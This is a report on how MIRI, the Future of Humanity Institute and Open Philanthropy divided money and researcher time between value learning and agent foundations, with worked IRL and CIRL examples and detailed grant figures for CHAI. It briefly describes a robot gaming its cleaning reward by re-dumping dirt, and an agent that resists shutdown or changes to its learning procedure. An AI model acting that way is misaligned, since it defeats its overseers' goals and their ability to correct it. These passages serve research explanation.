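# How much money and researcher time MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy gave to value learning

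## The institutions, the research they paid for, and why the split matters

Value learning is research on how an AI system can infer what people want from their behaviour, feedback or other evidence, and act on it. It is one branch of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue goals that serve people. Between 2014 and 2021, three closely connected institutions supported this work: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. They also supported mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning agent should form beliefs and make choices, whose connection to what people want is less obvious. None of these institutions published figures showing how much money or researcher time went to each kind of research.

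### Learning what a person wants

Soares points out in *The Value Learning Problem* that a machine does what its program specifies, which may not be what the programmer intended. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) borrow a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Value learning is an attempt to avoid this by having the machine work out the goal from evidence about people.

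The same paper gives an example simple enough to work through by hand. A person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each, without knowing which kind the person prefers. The person's preference is θ, a number between 0 and 1, and p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q to them. If the person makes two paperclips, the robot can infer that θ is probably above one half, so it makes 90 more paperclips.

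Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is one method for drawing such inferences. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the machine looks for behaviour that scores well. IRL starts with observed behaviour and infers the reward function that the behaviour seems to serve. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three algorithms for it and identified a persistent difficulty: a large set of reward functions will usually fit the same behaviour. For example, two paperclips are the best choice for a person with a θ of 0.51 and also for one with a θ of 0.99. IRL methods also assume that the person acts effectively to get what they want. That was still the standard assumption when *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposed inferring some of a person's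 values from their other values, rather than from behaviour alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in applying IRL to people. First, a robot that adopted a person's reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself after watching the person get coffee in the morning. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximizing the person's reward. Second, IRL assumes the person is just doing the task efficiently, but a person who knows that a robot is learning from them can do better by teaching it. Their model of this situation, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game in which the person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward parameters θ, and the robot must learn them while acting.

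The office supplies example shows the difference. Take a person with a θ of 0.52, who barely prefers paperclips. Alone, they would make two paperclips (worth 1.04) rather than one of each item (worth 1). A robot that started out treating every θ as equally likely and assumed the person behaved efficiently would then estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, which this person values at 46.8. If the person had made one of each, the robot would have inferred near-indifference and made 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person therefore loses 0.04 on their own turn but gains 3.2 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that the best behaviour in isolation may not be the best in a CIRL game. They also proved that the robot can play optimally using only the current state of the world and its current belief about θ, which makes these games much easier to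 solve than the wider class of cooperative games with private information.

Office supplies are a much narrower subject than human values in general. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the broadest aim, which is to learn an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise.

### Where MIRI's 2014 agenda put value learning

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the programme that guided MIRI's technical research. It starts from three challenges: designing an agent that reliably pursues its goals, ensuring it cooperates when its programmers correct it, and specifying goals worth pursuing. It groups six topics under these challenges and lists a few open problems for each topic.

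| Part of the agenda | Topic | The question in plain terms | Open problems listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly reliable agent designs | Realistic world-models | How can an agent learn about a world that contains the agent itself? | 2 |
| Highly reliable agent designs | Decision theory | What makes one available action the best one? | 2 |
| Highly reliable agent designs | Logical uncertainty | How likely is a mathematical claim that nobody has yet proved or refuted? | 2 |
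| Highly reliable agent designs | Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason about agents smarter than itself? | 2 |
| Error-tolerant agent designs | Error tolerance | What would make an agent accept correction when its goals are wrong? | 3 |
| Value specification | Value specification | How can an agent learn what its operators want? | 4 |

Decision theory is the study of which action is best for an agent, given its preferences. It runs into difficulty when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player either cooperates or defects. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed, and so defects. But the copy runs the same program and will make the same move, so either both cooperate or both defect, and the first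 outcome is better. A satisfactory theory has to account for this logical link between two players who cannot physically affect each other. Soares and Fallenstein also raise harder cases, in which the other player runs the same algorithm in a different programming language or does the same thing only 98 per cent of the time.

Their example of logical uncertainty is a box with one chute going in and two coming out. Inside, a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly complicated contraption, carries a ball from the top to one of the exits. Someone might not know which exit the ball will take because they do not know which machine is in the box, and ordinary probability theory handles that well. They might also know exactly which machine it is and still be unable to work out where the ball will go. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this second kind of ignorance because it assumes that reasoners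 already know every logical consequence of their beliefs, which no real person or machine does.

Soares and Fallenstein use chess to explain why these puzzles matter to anyone worried about dangerous AI. Long before a chess program could play well, Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that searched a tree of moves. Nobody could run that search in full, but programmers could use it as a standard for judging practical shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar standard for reasoning in general, because they thought testing alone could not justify confidence in a system that may act in ways its testers never imagined.

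Value learning comes under value specification, at the end of the list. Soares and Fallenstein consider training a system on examples that people have labelled good or bad. They warn that if the good examples all show happy people, the simplest rule that fits them may favour human-shaped things that imitate happiness, and the system might build animatronic dolls. They therefore want systems that notice what the training examples leave open and ask their operators about it. They also want systems that build a model of the operator and extract preferences from it, and they call IRL "a good start" on this. But a machine could understand what its operators intended without pursuing it, just as people know why natural selection made sex pleasurable and use contraceptives anyway. MIRI released Soares's paper on value learning in January 2015, as the last of six reports supporting the agenda, according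 to MIRI's *New report* (2015).

Value specification is one of the agenda's six topics and accounts for four of its fifteen open problems. Soares and Fallenstein label one of those four philosophical rather than technical. Neither fraction measures effort, and the topics overlap. For example, a system that learns values in terms of its own model of the world will go astray if that model changes, and the agenda lists much of that difficulty under realistic world-models.

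The agenda's title uses "agent foundations" for all six topics, including value specification. That usage would put value learning on both sides of the comparison, so from here on "agent foundations" means the programme without value specification.

Soares and Fallenstein say they chose problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were working on, that concerned alignment in particular, and that people could not safely hand over to AI systems later. They also say that reliable agent design offered the largest number of tractable questions. This concerns where work could start and doesn't settle which of the three challenges matters most.

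### Who paid and who did the research

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, which reviewed MIRI's work before making a grant in 2016, the institute spent several early years on writing and persuasion about AI safety. Open Philanthropy also credits it with detailed public writing, from as far back as 2001, on the value alignment problem, which is roughly the problem of getting a machine's goals to match people's. In 2013 the institute took its present name and turned mainly to technical research. It employed researchers directly, and Soares was its executive director at the time of the review. In May 2016 it announced a second research agenda, on machine learning, to run alongside its first. MIRI still exists, but in 2023 it began to put policy and public communication ahead of research.

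The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI, a research group at Oxford University, in 2005. The Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, and it closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, gives its peak size as around 40 staff, just before the pandemic. Its staff worked on an unusually wide range of subjects, including extinction risks, biosecurity, AI governance, population ethics and the apparent absence of aliens. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Sandberg lists learning values through IRL as one strand of its safety research, alongside isolating AI systems, making them interruptible and keeping a human in the training loop. The institute's total headcount is therefore a poor guide to how much researcher time went to value learning. Sandberg worked at FHI and warns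 that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

Open Philanthropy gives grants, and the recipients employ the researchers. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, but this report uses the older name because it fits the period covered. According to the announcement of the change, the organisation's work on AI safety began in 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

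The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a university centre at Berkeley led by Stuart Russell, who co-invented those early IRL algorithms. It announced its launch on 29 August 2016, with a five-year grant from Open Philanthropy (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, describes its focus as training AI systems to understand what a person really wants. Open Philanthropy (2016) lists possible research topics for the centre, including IRL from text and video, reward functions that contain vague terms such as "health", the inconsistency of human values, and trade-offs between people. Neither decision theory nor logical uncertainty is on the list. Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, three of the four people who wrote the CIRL paper, were among the centre's leaders and collaborators.

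Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI appear both in its list of grants and in MIRI's budget, so adding the two totals counts that money twice. Researchers also worked across the institutions. Dewey moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy, where he spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda for the 2016 review, and Armstrong wrote about error tolerance with MIRI researchers while he was at FHI.

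### The dispute, and what a count could add

One account is that agent foundations theorists neglected value learning because they were drawn to logic and decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein addressed a mild form of this complaint in 2014, when they granted that a more intuitive list of alignment problems might put more emphasis on value learning. Another account is that the theorists valued the problem but left it to people better placed to work on it, such as machine-learning researchers with university laboratories. This fits with Soares and Fallenstein calling a solution "vital" and avoiding crowded fields on principle. But they counted value specification among the uncrowded topics too, so their agenda is weak evidence that they were already leaving it to others.

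Money and working time are better evidence here than statements of esteem, which both accounts predict. If MIRI spent next to nothing on value learning even before CHAI existed, anyone who says it was leaving the work to better-placed people has to name those people. If MIRI's share fell after 2016 while Open Philanthropy paid for the same work at Berkeley, a division of labour becomes easier to believe. One institute may also have neglected value learning while the field as a whole did not, and we can only check that by comparing figures for several institutions.

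Money and researcher time need separate counts because a doctoral student costs much less than a senior researcher, so a project can take many hours but little money. Even accurate figures would not show why an institution spent what it did. A small share might reflect a low opinion of value learning, a shortage of problems that anyone knew how to attack, or a sensible judgement about who was good at what. The evidence is scattered across grant pages, budgets, staff lists and research reviews, and no one can calculate a total from it without first deciding which work counts as value learning.

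## Deciding what counts as value learning and what to measure

Any count of value-learning work depends on two choices. The first is which work to include, such as whether a grant for teaching robots to respect social norms counts. The second is whether to record a three-year grant as one large sum in the year of the award or as a smaller sum in each year of the work. These choices can matter more than errors in the figures. In a public spreadsheet of AI safety budgets from 2017, MIRI's spending on logic is either five times or twice the field's spending on value learning, depending on which rows one adds up.

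### A narrow count and a broad count

The narrow count includes a project if its main aim is to use evidence about people to work out what they want. IRL and CIRL qualify. The broad count adds error tolerance, training from human feedback, and machine ethics (the attempt to make machines act on moral principles). Neither count includes decision theory, logical uncertainty or the rest of agent foundations. A system that learned values might need them one day, but including work for that reason would let in almost any research on reasoning.

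The narrow count is the better test of the complaint that alignment theorists neglected the problem of learning human values. The broad count is fairer to an institution whose staff worked on the human side of alignment in other ways, such as studying how people could correct a faulty system.

Both counts classify projects, not institutions, by their main aim. A project whose aims can't be separated goes in the broad count only. The project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* are useful for testing these rules. The institute, a non-profit, awarded about $7 million to 37 teams in 2015, including $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. The summaries describe plans, though, and researchers change their plans. MIRI's proposal put corrigibility (accepting correction) first among its problems, but the institute's list of publications from the programme includes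 several MIRI papers on logical uncertainty.

### Hard cases

The narrow count excludes corrigibility. Soares and Fallenstein place it under error tolerance and describe a toy version called the shutdown problem. The task is to give an agent preferences that make it switch itself off when someone presses a button, without giving it an incentive to cause or prevent the press. Solving this problem doesn't require finding out what the person at the button wants. Soares and Fallenstein also argue that learning values would not make an agent corrigible, because an agent that learned values by observing people would still have a reason to resist changes to its learning procedure, even if the procedure was faulty. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) also separates the two problems, listing 24 research agendas under the difficulty of specifying values and six under corrigibility.

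CIRL is harder to classify because it combines learning and correction. MIRI (2016) called it a value learning framework "with implications for corrigibility". The robot can treat an order to stop as evidence about the person's reward. The narrow count includes CIRL because learning is the model's main purpose.

Training from human feedback is the hardest method to place. Usually, people compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers use that model's scores to train the system. The second model clearly infers something about preferences. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a researcher at CHAI, groups this method with IRL under "Value learning & specification", and there is a good case for doing the same. But developers can also use human feedback simply to make a system better at tasks that are hard to score automatically,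 without asking what the raters value or whether their ratings reflect it. Counting all such training would partly measure ordinary product development. It therefore goes in the broad count, unless the research is about the inference itself, such as how to recover a preference from inconsistent ratings.

A similar distinction applies to Paul Christiano's $50,000 project at Berkeley on human oversight. He proposed a system whose behaviour would depend on what a human operator would have done if involved. The project falls in the broad count because the system has to predict a person's decision but doesn't have to work out the preference behind it.

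How a machine ethics project is counted depends on where its principles come from. Daniel Weld's project at the University of Washington aimed to give planning algorithms a set of social norms that they would not knowingly violate. People would supply the norms, so the project belongs only in the broad count. So does Francesca Rossi's project at Padova, *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*, which concerned the moral principles that people and machines should follow when they make decisions together. Vincent Conitzer's team at Duke wanted AI systems to consider rights, promises and family roles as well as consequences. They planned to find the relevant factors in moral philosophy, in surveys, and by using machine learning to see what affects people's moral judgements. Only the surveys and the machine learning are ways of inferring human values from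 evidence. The project summary doesn't break down the $200,000 by method, so the project goes in the broad count.

Some work on human irrationality belongs in the narrow count, although it looks more like psychology than AI. A student who watches television the night before an exam may not care about the exam, or may care and be procrastinating. IRL's usual assumption that people act effectively always leads to the conclusion that the student doesn't care. Owain Evans's project at Oxford set out to infer preferences from the choices of people who plan badly, procrastinate or act on impulse, and to compare the results with the preferences those people stated. Russell's project at Berkeley dealt with a related problem, and its summary points out that our failure to cure cancer is no evidence that we don't care about it. In both projects, a theory of human error is part of the method for inferring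 preferences from behaviour. Neither count includes a $111,757 grant to the Center for Applied Rationality, which planned to train AI students to overcome their own biases, because that work was not part of such a method.

### Commitments, spending and researchers' time

Funders announce grants with a date and a sum, so commitments are the easiest figures to find. Governments can measure research funding in much the same way. The OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015) describes a method of identifying the items in a government's budget that may support research and estimating how much of each one does. This produces figures sooner and connects them to the government's aims. A foundation's commitments likewise show what it chose to support and when. Comparing them with an annual budget is misleading, though, because the full sum of a five-year grant appears in the first year.

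Annualising the amounts removes that distortion, but only if we know how long the work lasted. The Future of Life Institute allowed projects of up to three years, but most of its summaries don't give a length, and at least one project, Adrian Weller's at Cambridge, was for only one year.

Actual spending is the fairest figure to compare with MIRI's budget, but it is rarely public for individual projects. Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, wanted to count money when the work was done, so he had to estimate spending. He assumed that every team with a Future of Life Institute grant spent nothing in 2015, 37 per cent of its award in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the remaining 32 per cent later.

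The Future of Life Institute had begun paying in 2015. According to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016), it spent $2.9 million that year, 89 per cent of it on research grants. Those grants came to about 36 per cent of what it had awarded. MIRI expected its final instalment in 2017: $80,000, or 32 per cent of its $250,000 award. Farquhar seems to have taken the institute's payment schedule and moved it a year later. He said he had delayed the figures somewhat because money takes months to get through university bureaucracies.

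Eight of these projects appear in Farquhar's data as "value loading", an older term for giving a machine human values. The institute awarded them $1,268,612 in total. The table shows that sum in three ways, all in millions of dollars. The annualised row is calculated as if every project ran for three years from September 2015.

| Unit | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 1.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
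| Annualised amounts | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Farquhar's estimated spending | 0 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

For 2016 and 2017 the annualised amounts are within $0.04 million of Farquhar's estimates, so it makes little difference which are used. Commitments differ greatly from both, and comparing them with MIRI's budget for 2016 alone would show no money for these eight projects.

Researcher-years come closest to measuring effort. Farquhar warned that a researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much in his figures, regardless of any change in the value of their work. The gap was much smaller for MIRI, whose 2016 budget of about $1.75 million comes to $250,000 for each of its seven technical research staff, compared with the $300,000 Farquhar assumed per researcher in industry. Some recipients of small academic grants cost far less. For example,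 Kaj Sotala's whole project on how AI systems might learn human moral concepts received $20,000.

It is hard to decide whom to include in researcher-years and how much of their time to count. MIRI's figure of seven leaves out six research associates and interns, as well as the executive director, who did some technical research but spent most of his time on administration. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* distinguishes headcount from full-time equivalents, and an organisation's own staff from outside contributors. Someone who spends half their time on research counts as one researcher by headcount but as half in full-time equivalents.

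A useful count of researcher-years has to start from what each person worked on, because even a careful staff count can combine several subjects. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) lists MIRI with ten full-time equivalents under "Agent foundations" and FHI with ten under "Misc technical AI safety research", but neither figure separates out the people who worked on value learning.

Annualised amounts are the best common unit for grants and budgets. Commitments are better for judging what a funder chose to do in a particular year, and researcher-years should be counted separately.

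### The 2014–2017 spreadsheet

Sebastian Farquhar's survey estimated that AI safety spending grew from $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at FHI and MIRI, to about $6.6 million in 2016. The survey appeared on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog in February 2017, and AI Impacts (2017), a research project on the future of AI, reposted it that month.

The figures come from a spreadsheet of 45 rows, most of them for a single programme at a single organisation. Its totals for technical work and for strategy match those in the survey to within $0.01 million, so the file is almost certainly Farquhar's. For 2017, the survey gives $0.16 million for ethics and $1.10 million for outreach, but the spreadsheet has these two totals the other way round, so the labels in the published table are probably swapped.

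Farquhar included self-described AI safety projects and others that people in the field pointed out to him. He left out research on subjects such as verification and transparency if people were doing it for reasons other than AI safety. Where only part of an organisation worked on AI safety, he estimated the share. He sorted the Future of Life Institute's projects by reading their abstracts and used websites for the rest. He acknowledged that he might have miscategorised some, but thought that "the major chunks of funding are likely to be right".

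Even the major chunks are a problem for a study of value learning. The eight "value loading" rows total about $0.46 million for 2016 and $0.40 million for 2017, while MIRI's main budget appears under "Logic", at $1.75 million and $2.00 million. By these labels, logic received nearly four times as much as value learning in 2016 and five times as much in 2017.

Two of the most relevant rows have other labels. Russell's $342,727 project at Berkeley is labelled "Technical", although its abstract describes the core of the work as a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of IRL, and the CIRL paper is among the programme's publications. CHAI is listed under "Technical Deep RL", meaning reinforcement learning with large neural networks, alongside DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI. IRL appears only in the programme name column. Counting both rows as value learning raises its total to $0.64 million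 for 2016 and $1.01 million for 2017. This change in classification alone lowers the 2017 ratio from 5:1 to 2:1.

Some of the eight original rows shouldn't be there, either. Long Ouyang's project is about program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a user's examples of what the program should do. He wanted the computer to take into account that people choose their examples to communicate something. A CIRL robot uses similar reasoning to learn from a person who is teaching it, but Ouyang's computer infers a specification for one program, which is narrower than a person's values.

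Bas Steunebrink's project at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, is further from value learning. He proposed testing whether a system that modifies itself keeps to the constraints people impose on it. In his abstract, he presents this as an alternative to mathematical proofs, which run into trouble when a system has to trust its own successors. This trouble is the problem of Vingean reflection, which belongs to agent foundations.

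The table below sorts these eight rows, and three with other labels, by the narrow and broad rules. Amounts are Farquhar's estimates in millions of dollars.

| Project | Farquhar's label | 2016 | 2017 | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI: IRL | Technical Deep RL | 0.05 | 0.50 | Both counts |
| Russell: cooperative IRL | Technical | 0.13 | 0.11 | Both counts |
| Evans: preferences of imperfect planners | Value loading | 0.08 | 0.07 | Both counts |
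| Sotala: learning moral concepts | Value loading | 0.01 | 0.01 | Both counts |
| Rossi: principles for joint decisions | Value loading | 0.10 | 0.09 | Broad count only |
| Conitzer: moral judgement in AI systems | Value loading | 0.07 | 0.06 | Broad count only |
| Weld: ethical limits on planning | Value loading | 0.07 | 0.06 | Broad count only |
| Weller: AI agents that police other agents | Value loading | 0.02 | 0.02 | Broad count only |
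| Christiano: human oversight | Technical | 0.02 | 0.02 | Broad count only |
| Steunebrink: self-modifying systems | Value loading | 0.07 | 0.06 | Neither |
| Ouyang: program synthesis | Value loading | 0.04 | 0.03 | Neither |

The narrow count comes to $0.27 million for 2016 and $0.69 million for 2017, and the broad count to $0.55 million and $0.94 million. Dividing MIRI's "Logic" budget by each total gives these ratios:

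| Rows counted as value learning | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's "value loading" label | 3.8 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| The same rows plus CHAI and Russell | 2.7 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
| Narrow count | 6.5 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Broad count | 3.2 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |

Much of the difference between the two years comes from CHAI's $0.50 million for 2017, which is an uncertain figure. Farquhar called his 2017 data "a very loose guess" and had not checked with the new centres how fast they could grow. The narrow ratio for 2017 would be 4.5 to 1 if CHAI spent half as much as he expected, and 1.7 to 1 if it spent twice as much.

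Other entries are no more certain. Farquhar gives "Conversation" as his source for FHI's main budget. His note on OpenAI is "Maybe PC full, and 50% DA?", apparently the initials of two researchers and the share of their time that went to safety. Another entry is $0.50 million in 2017 for a Cambridge centre's programme on "Value alignment and policy implications", a title too vague to classify. Including it would raise the broad count for that year to $1.44 million.

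The label on MIRI's budget could matter more than any of these. Farquhar took the budget from MIRI's 2016 fundraising appeal, in which MIRI also said it would spend about half its time on its new machine-learning agenda. That agenda dealt mainly with error tolerance and value specification. Moving half of the 2017 budget from logic to the broad count would leave $1.00 million for logic and $1.94 million for value learning in the broad sense. This plan is reason enough not to count the whole budget as spending on logic, though MIRI's staff may have ended up dividing their time differently.

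FHI has the same problem. Apart from Evans's grant, its money appears under "AI strategy", so any other technical research by its staff does not show up separately.

The spreadsheet also has a separate row for MIRI's Future of Life Institute project, at $0.09 million for 2016 and $0.08 million for 2017. MIRI listed the last instalment of that grant among its expected income, so its main budget probably already included the money. Counting it twice would inflate MIRI's total by about 5 per cent. The ratios above use only the main budget, so double counting does not affect them.

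Correcting all these entries still wouldn't show how any one institution divided its resources. The "Logic" row covers MIRI alone, while the value-learning rows cover work done at several universities without MIRI's direction or funding. A 2 to 1 ratio between them therefore doesn't mean that MIRI spent twice as much on logic as on value learning.

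## Counting the money given to the Center for Human-Compatible AI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is the easiest case to count because Open Philanthropy published a list of research topics with the grant that founded it. By that list alone, nearly all the money would count as value learning, but CHAI's publications suggest a much lower share, about two-fifths on the narrow count.

### The founding grant

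In August 2016, Open Philanthropy awarded the University of California, Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.11 million a year, to launch CHAI. It gave MIRI $500,000 the same month. Open Philanthropy listed four topics the centre might work on but did not make them a condition of the grant. Three belong in the narrow count: IRL from several kinds of source, vaguely defined goals and the structure of human values. The fourth, a group of more philosophical questions such as whether values stay stable over time, belongs only in the broad count.

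Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant had very little to do with these topics. It wanted a place where researchers curious about AI safety could learn about it and perhaps make it their career, and where people already working on it could spend more time on it. It hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make AI safety an established part of mainstream AI, and its research into how new fields grow suggested that successful philanthropists often paid for such centres. It also thought Stuart Russell was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority it knew of. All these reasons would have applied equally if Russell had proposed a different technical programme. The grant is therefore good evidence that value learning received money, but only weak evidence that Open Philanthropy preferred it to agent foundations.

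Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The grant covered about three-quarters of the lower first-year figure. Besides his Future of Life Institute grant of about $340,000, he already had $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, and about $280,000 from the US military's research funder, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. But he had plans for most of this money. He had also asked the US National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. The selection process was very competitive and the decision was months away, and Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for it. Open Philanthropy knew of no other donor likely to give a large sum soon.

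Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50 per cent chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

### Did the forecast come true?

Late in 2018, an outside reviewer who had seen CHAI's detailed finances estimated that it would spend about $3 million in 2019. CHAI was therefore probably already spending close to $2 million a year by late 2018, but it may not have reached that level by the August deadline.

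The same reviewer thought CHAI had about two years of expenses in reserve, including grants that donors had promised but not yet paid. At $3 million a year, that is $6 million, more than the whole founding grant, which CHAI had by then been drawing on for over two years. CHAI must have found substantial money elsewhere, which Open Philanthropy had not foreseen.

The evidence on reputation comes from *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation to donors by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. It cites a 2017 assessment by Daniel Dewey, by then at Open Philanthropy, that there was some evidence CHAI was helping the technical field to grow. Founders Pledge relied on Open Philanthropy's research and had received grants from it, so the recommendation is not independent. That doesn't matter much here, because the forecast was only about the views of Open Philanthropy's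 own advisers. A more important limitation is that Dewey was on Open Philanthropy's staff and may not have been one of those advisers.

### Later grants and other donors

Open Philanthropy later supported CHAI directly and through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate organisation that hired engineers to work with the centre.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Term | Amount per year | Purpose |
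|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1,111,110 | Launching the centre |
| January 2019 | BERI | $250,000 | 1 year (assumed) | $250,000 | Machine-learning engineers |
| November 2019 | UC Berkeley | $200,000 | 2 years | $100,000 | Graduate students and postdocs |
| November 2019 | BERI | $705,000 | 2 years | $352,500 | Machine-learning researchers and support for CHAI |
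| January 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 | 5 years | $2,391,049 | Research and student training |

These grants total $18.67 million. That figure is somewhat too low because it leaves out a July 2017 grant to BERI that also supported BERI's work with CHAI.

Open Philanthropy gave the $200,000 as a supplement to the founding grant. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* dates it to November 2019, and Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* dates the larger award to the same month. According to Open Philanthropy, the larger award included one year's pay for researchers hired by BERI and two years of support for CHAI. It continued an arrangement from January 2019, made after conversations with professors and students convinced Open Philanthropy that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering help.

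The renewal was by far the largest award. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates it to January 2021, and Open Philanthropy notes that it updated the amount in April 2024. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* puts Open Philanthropy's total support at just over $17.1 million as of June 2022. If that total covers only the grants made directly to Berkeley, the renewal was originally about $11.3 million and the revision added about $0.6 million. The original figure better reflects what Open Philanthropy decided in 2021, while the revised figure better reflects what it eventually gave. By either figure, the renewal roughly doubled the annual amount.

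Other known donors gave much less. By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given nearly $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds over $120,000, according to the same EA Forum entry. Together they had given about 5 per cent as much as Open Philanthropy. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* also includes CHAI but gives no sum.

These donors cannot account for a $3 million budget in 2019. For that year, Open Philanthropy's grants work out at $1.44 million and the Leverhulme money at $0.15 million, which leaves about $1.4 million unaccounted for. Even if the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds had made all their grants to the centre in 2019, the gap would still be $0.5 million. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) described the centre's main support as gifts from organisations and individuals. Private donors therefore probably supplied much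 of the rest, and the large National Science Foundation grant probably never came.

### Staff, students and spending by year

CHAI started with Russell and seven other professors at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. By September 2020, Russell counted nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, around 30 graduate students and postdocs (roughly 25 of them doctoral students) and five staff. The centre also usually hosted about seven interns a year, according to Founders Pledge. Attendance at its annual workshop grew from 30 people in 2017 to 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when the event moved online. These figures suggest steady growth rather than one large round of hiring.

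The next report, Russell (2022), *CHAI Progress Report*, repeats the 2020 headcount word for word, so it is not a new count. It also records eight new graduate students and six completed doctorates in the 18 months to the end of 2021. Russell (2023), *Progress Report*, records that two students arrived and four finished in the following year. The number of students therefore seems to have changed little after 2020.

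No complete set of annual accounts is public, so the table below combines known figures with assumptions. Money is in millions of dollars.

| Year | Open Philanthropy grants, annualised | Estimated total spending | Graduate students and postdocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (from September) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 2017 | 1.11 | 1.50 | 6 |
| 2018 | 1.11 | 2.25 | 14 |
| 2019 | 1.44 | 3.00 | 21 |
| 2020 | 1.56 | 3.00 | 28 |
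| 2021 | 3.51 | 3.50 | 30 |
| Total | 9.10 | 13.62 | 100 person-years |

The 2017 spending estimate is the low end of Russell's range for the first year, and the 2019 estimate comes from the outside reviewer. The 2018 figure is halfway between them, and the 2020 figure is the same as 2019's. The 2021 estimate is roughly what Open Philanthropy's grants alone would have paid for, because the renewal overlapped with the last eight months of the founding grant. If CHAI started spending the renewal only when the founding grant ran out, Open Philanthropy's figure for 2021 falls to $1.92 million and its six-year total to $7.5 million.

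The last column assumes that headcount rose evenly from zero at the launch to 30 four years later, then stayed level. The total would be 120 person-years rather than 100 if CHAI had begun with ten students, which is possible because its professors already ran research groups. Doctoral students also teach and take courses. Counting each as three-quarters of a full-time researcher reduces the 100 person-years to about 79 researcher-years. The estimate leaves out the professors, who had many other duties.

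### Estimating the value-learning share from publications

CHAI's publications are the best available guide to how its researchers divided their time, but the full list is too broad. It includes work by the Cornell and Michigan groups and the psychologist Tom Griffiths's laboratory, and some of the papers are about electing a leader in a computer network or manipulating financial benchmarks. Professors with their own grants would probably have done much of that research without CHAI.

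The main sample therefore includes only papers with Russell, Pieter Abbeel or Anca Dragan as an author. It excludes books, press articles and policy reports. Each paper counts once. The narrow count covers papers whose main aim, judged from the title and any description by Russell, is to infer what people want. The broad count adds papers on accepting correction, learning from human teachers or ratings, and acting for several people who want different things. For 2021, the sample includes only papers at the three main machine-learning conferences, because Russell lists little of that year's robotics research.

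| Sample | Papers | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11 | 5 (45%) | 8 (73%) |
| 2019 | 23 | 9 (39%) | 13 (57%) |
| 2021, three conferences | 10 | 3 (30%) | 5 (50%) |
| All three | 44 | 17 (39%) | 26 (59%) |

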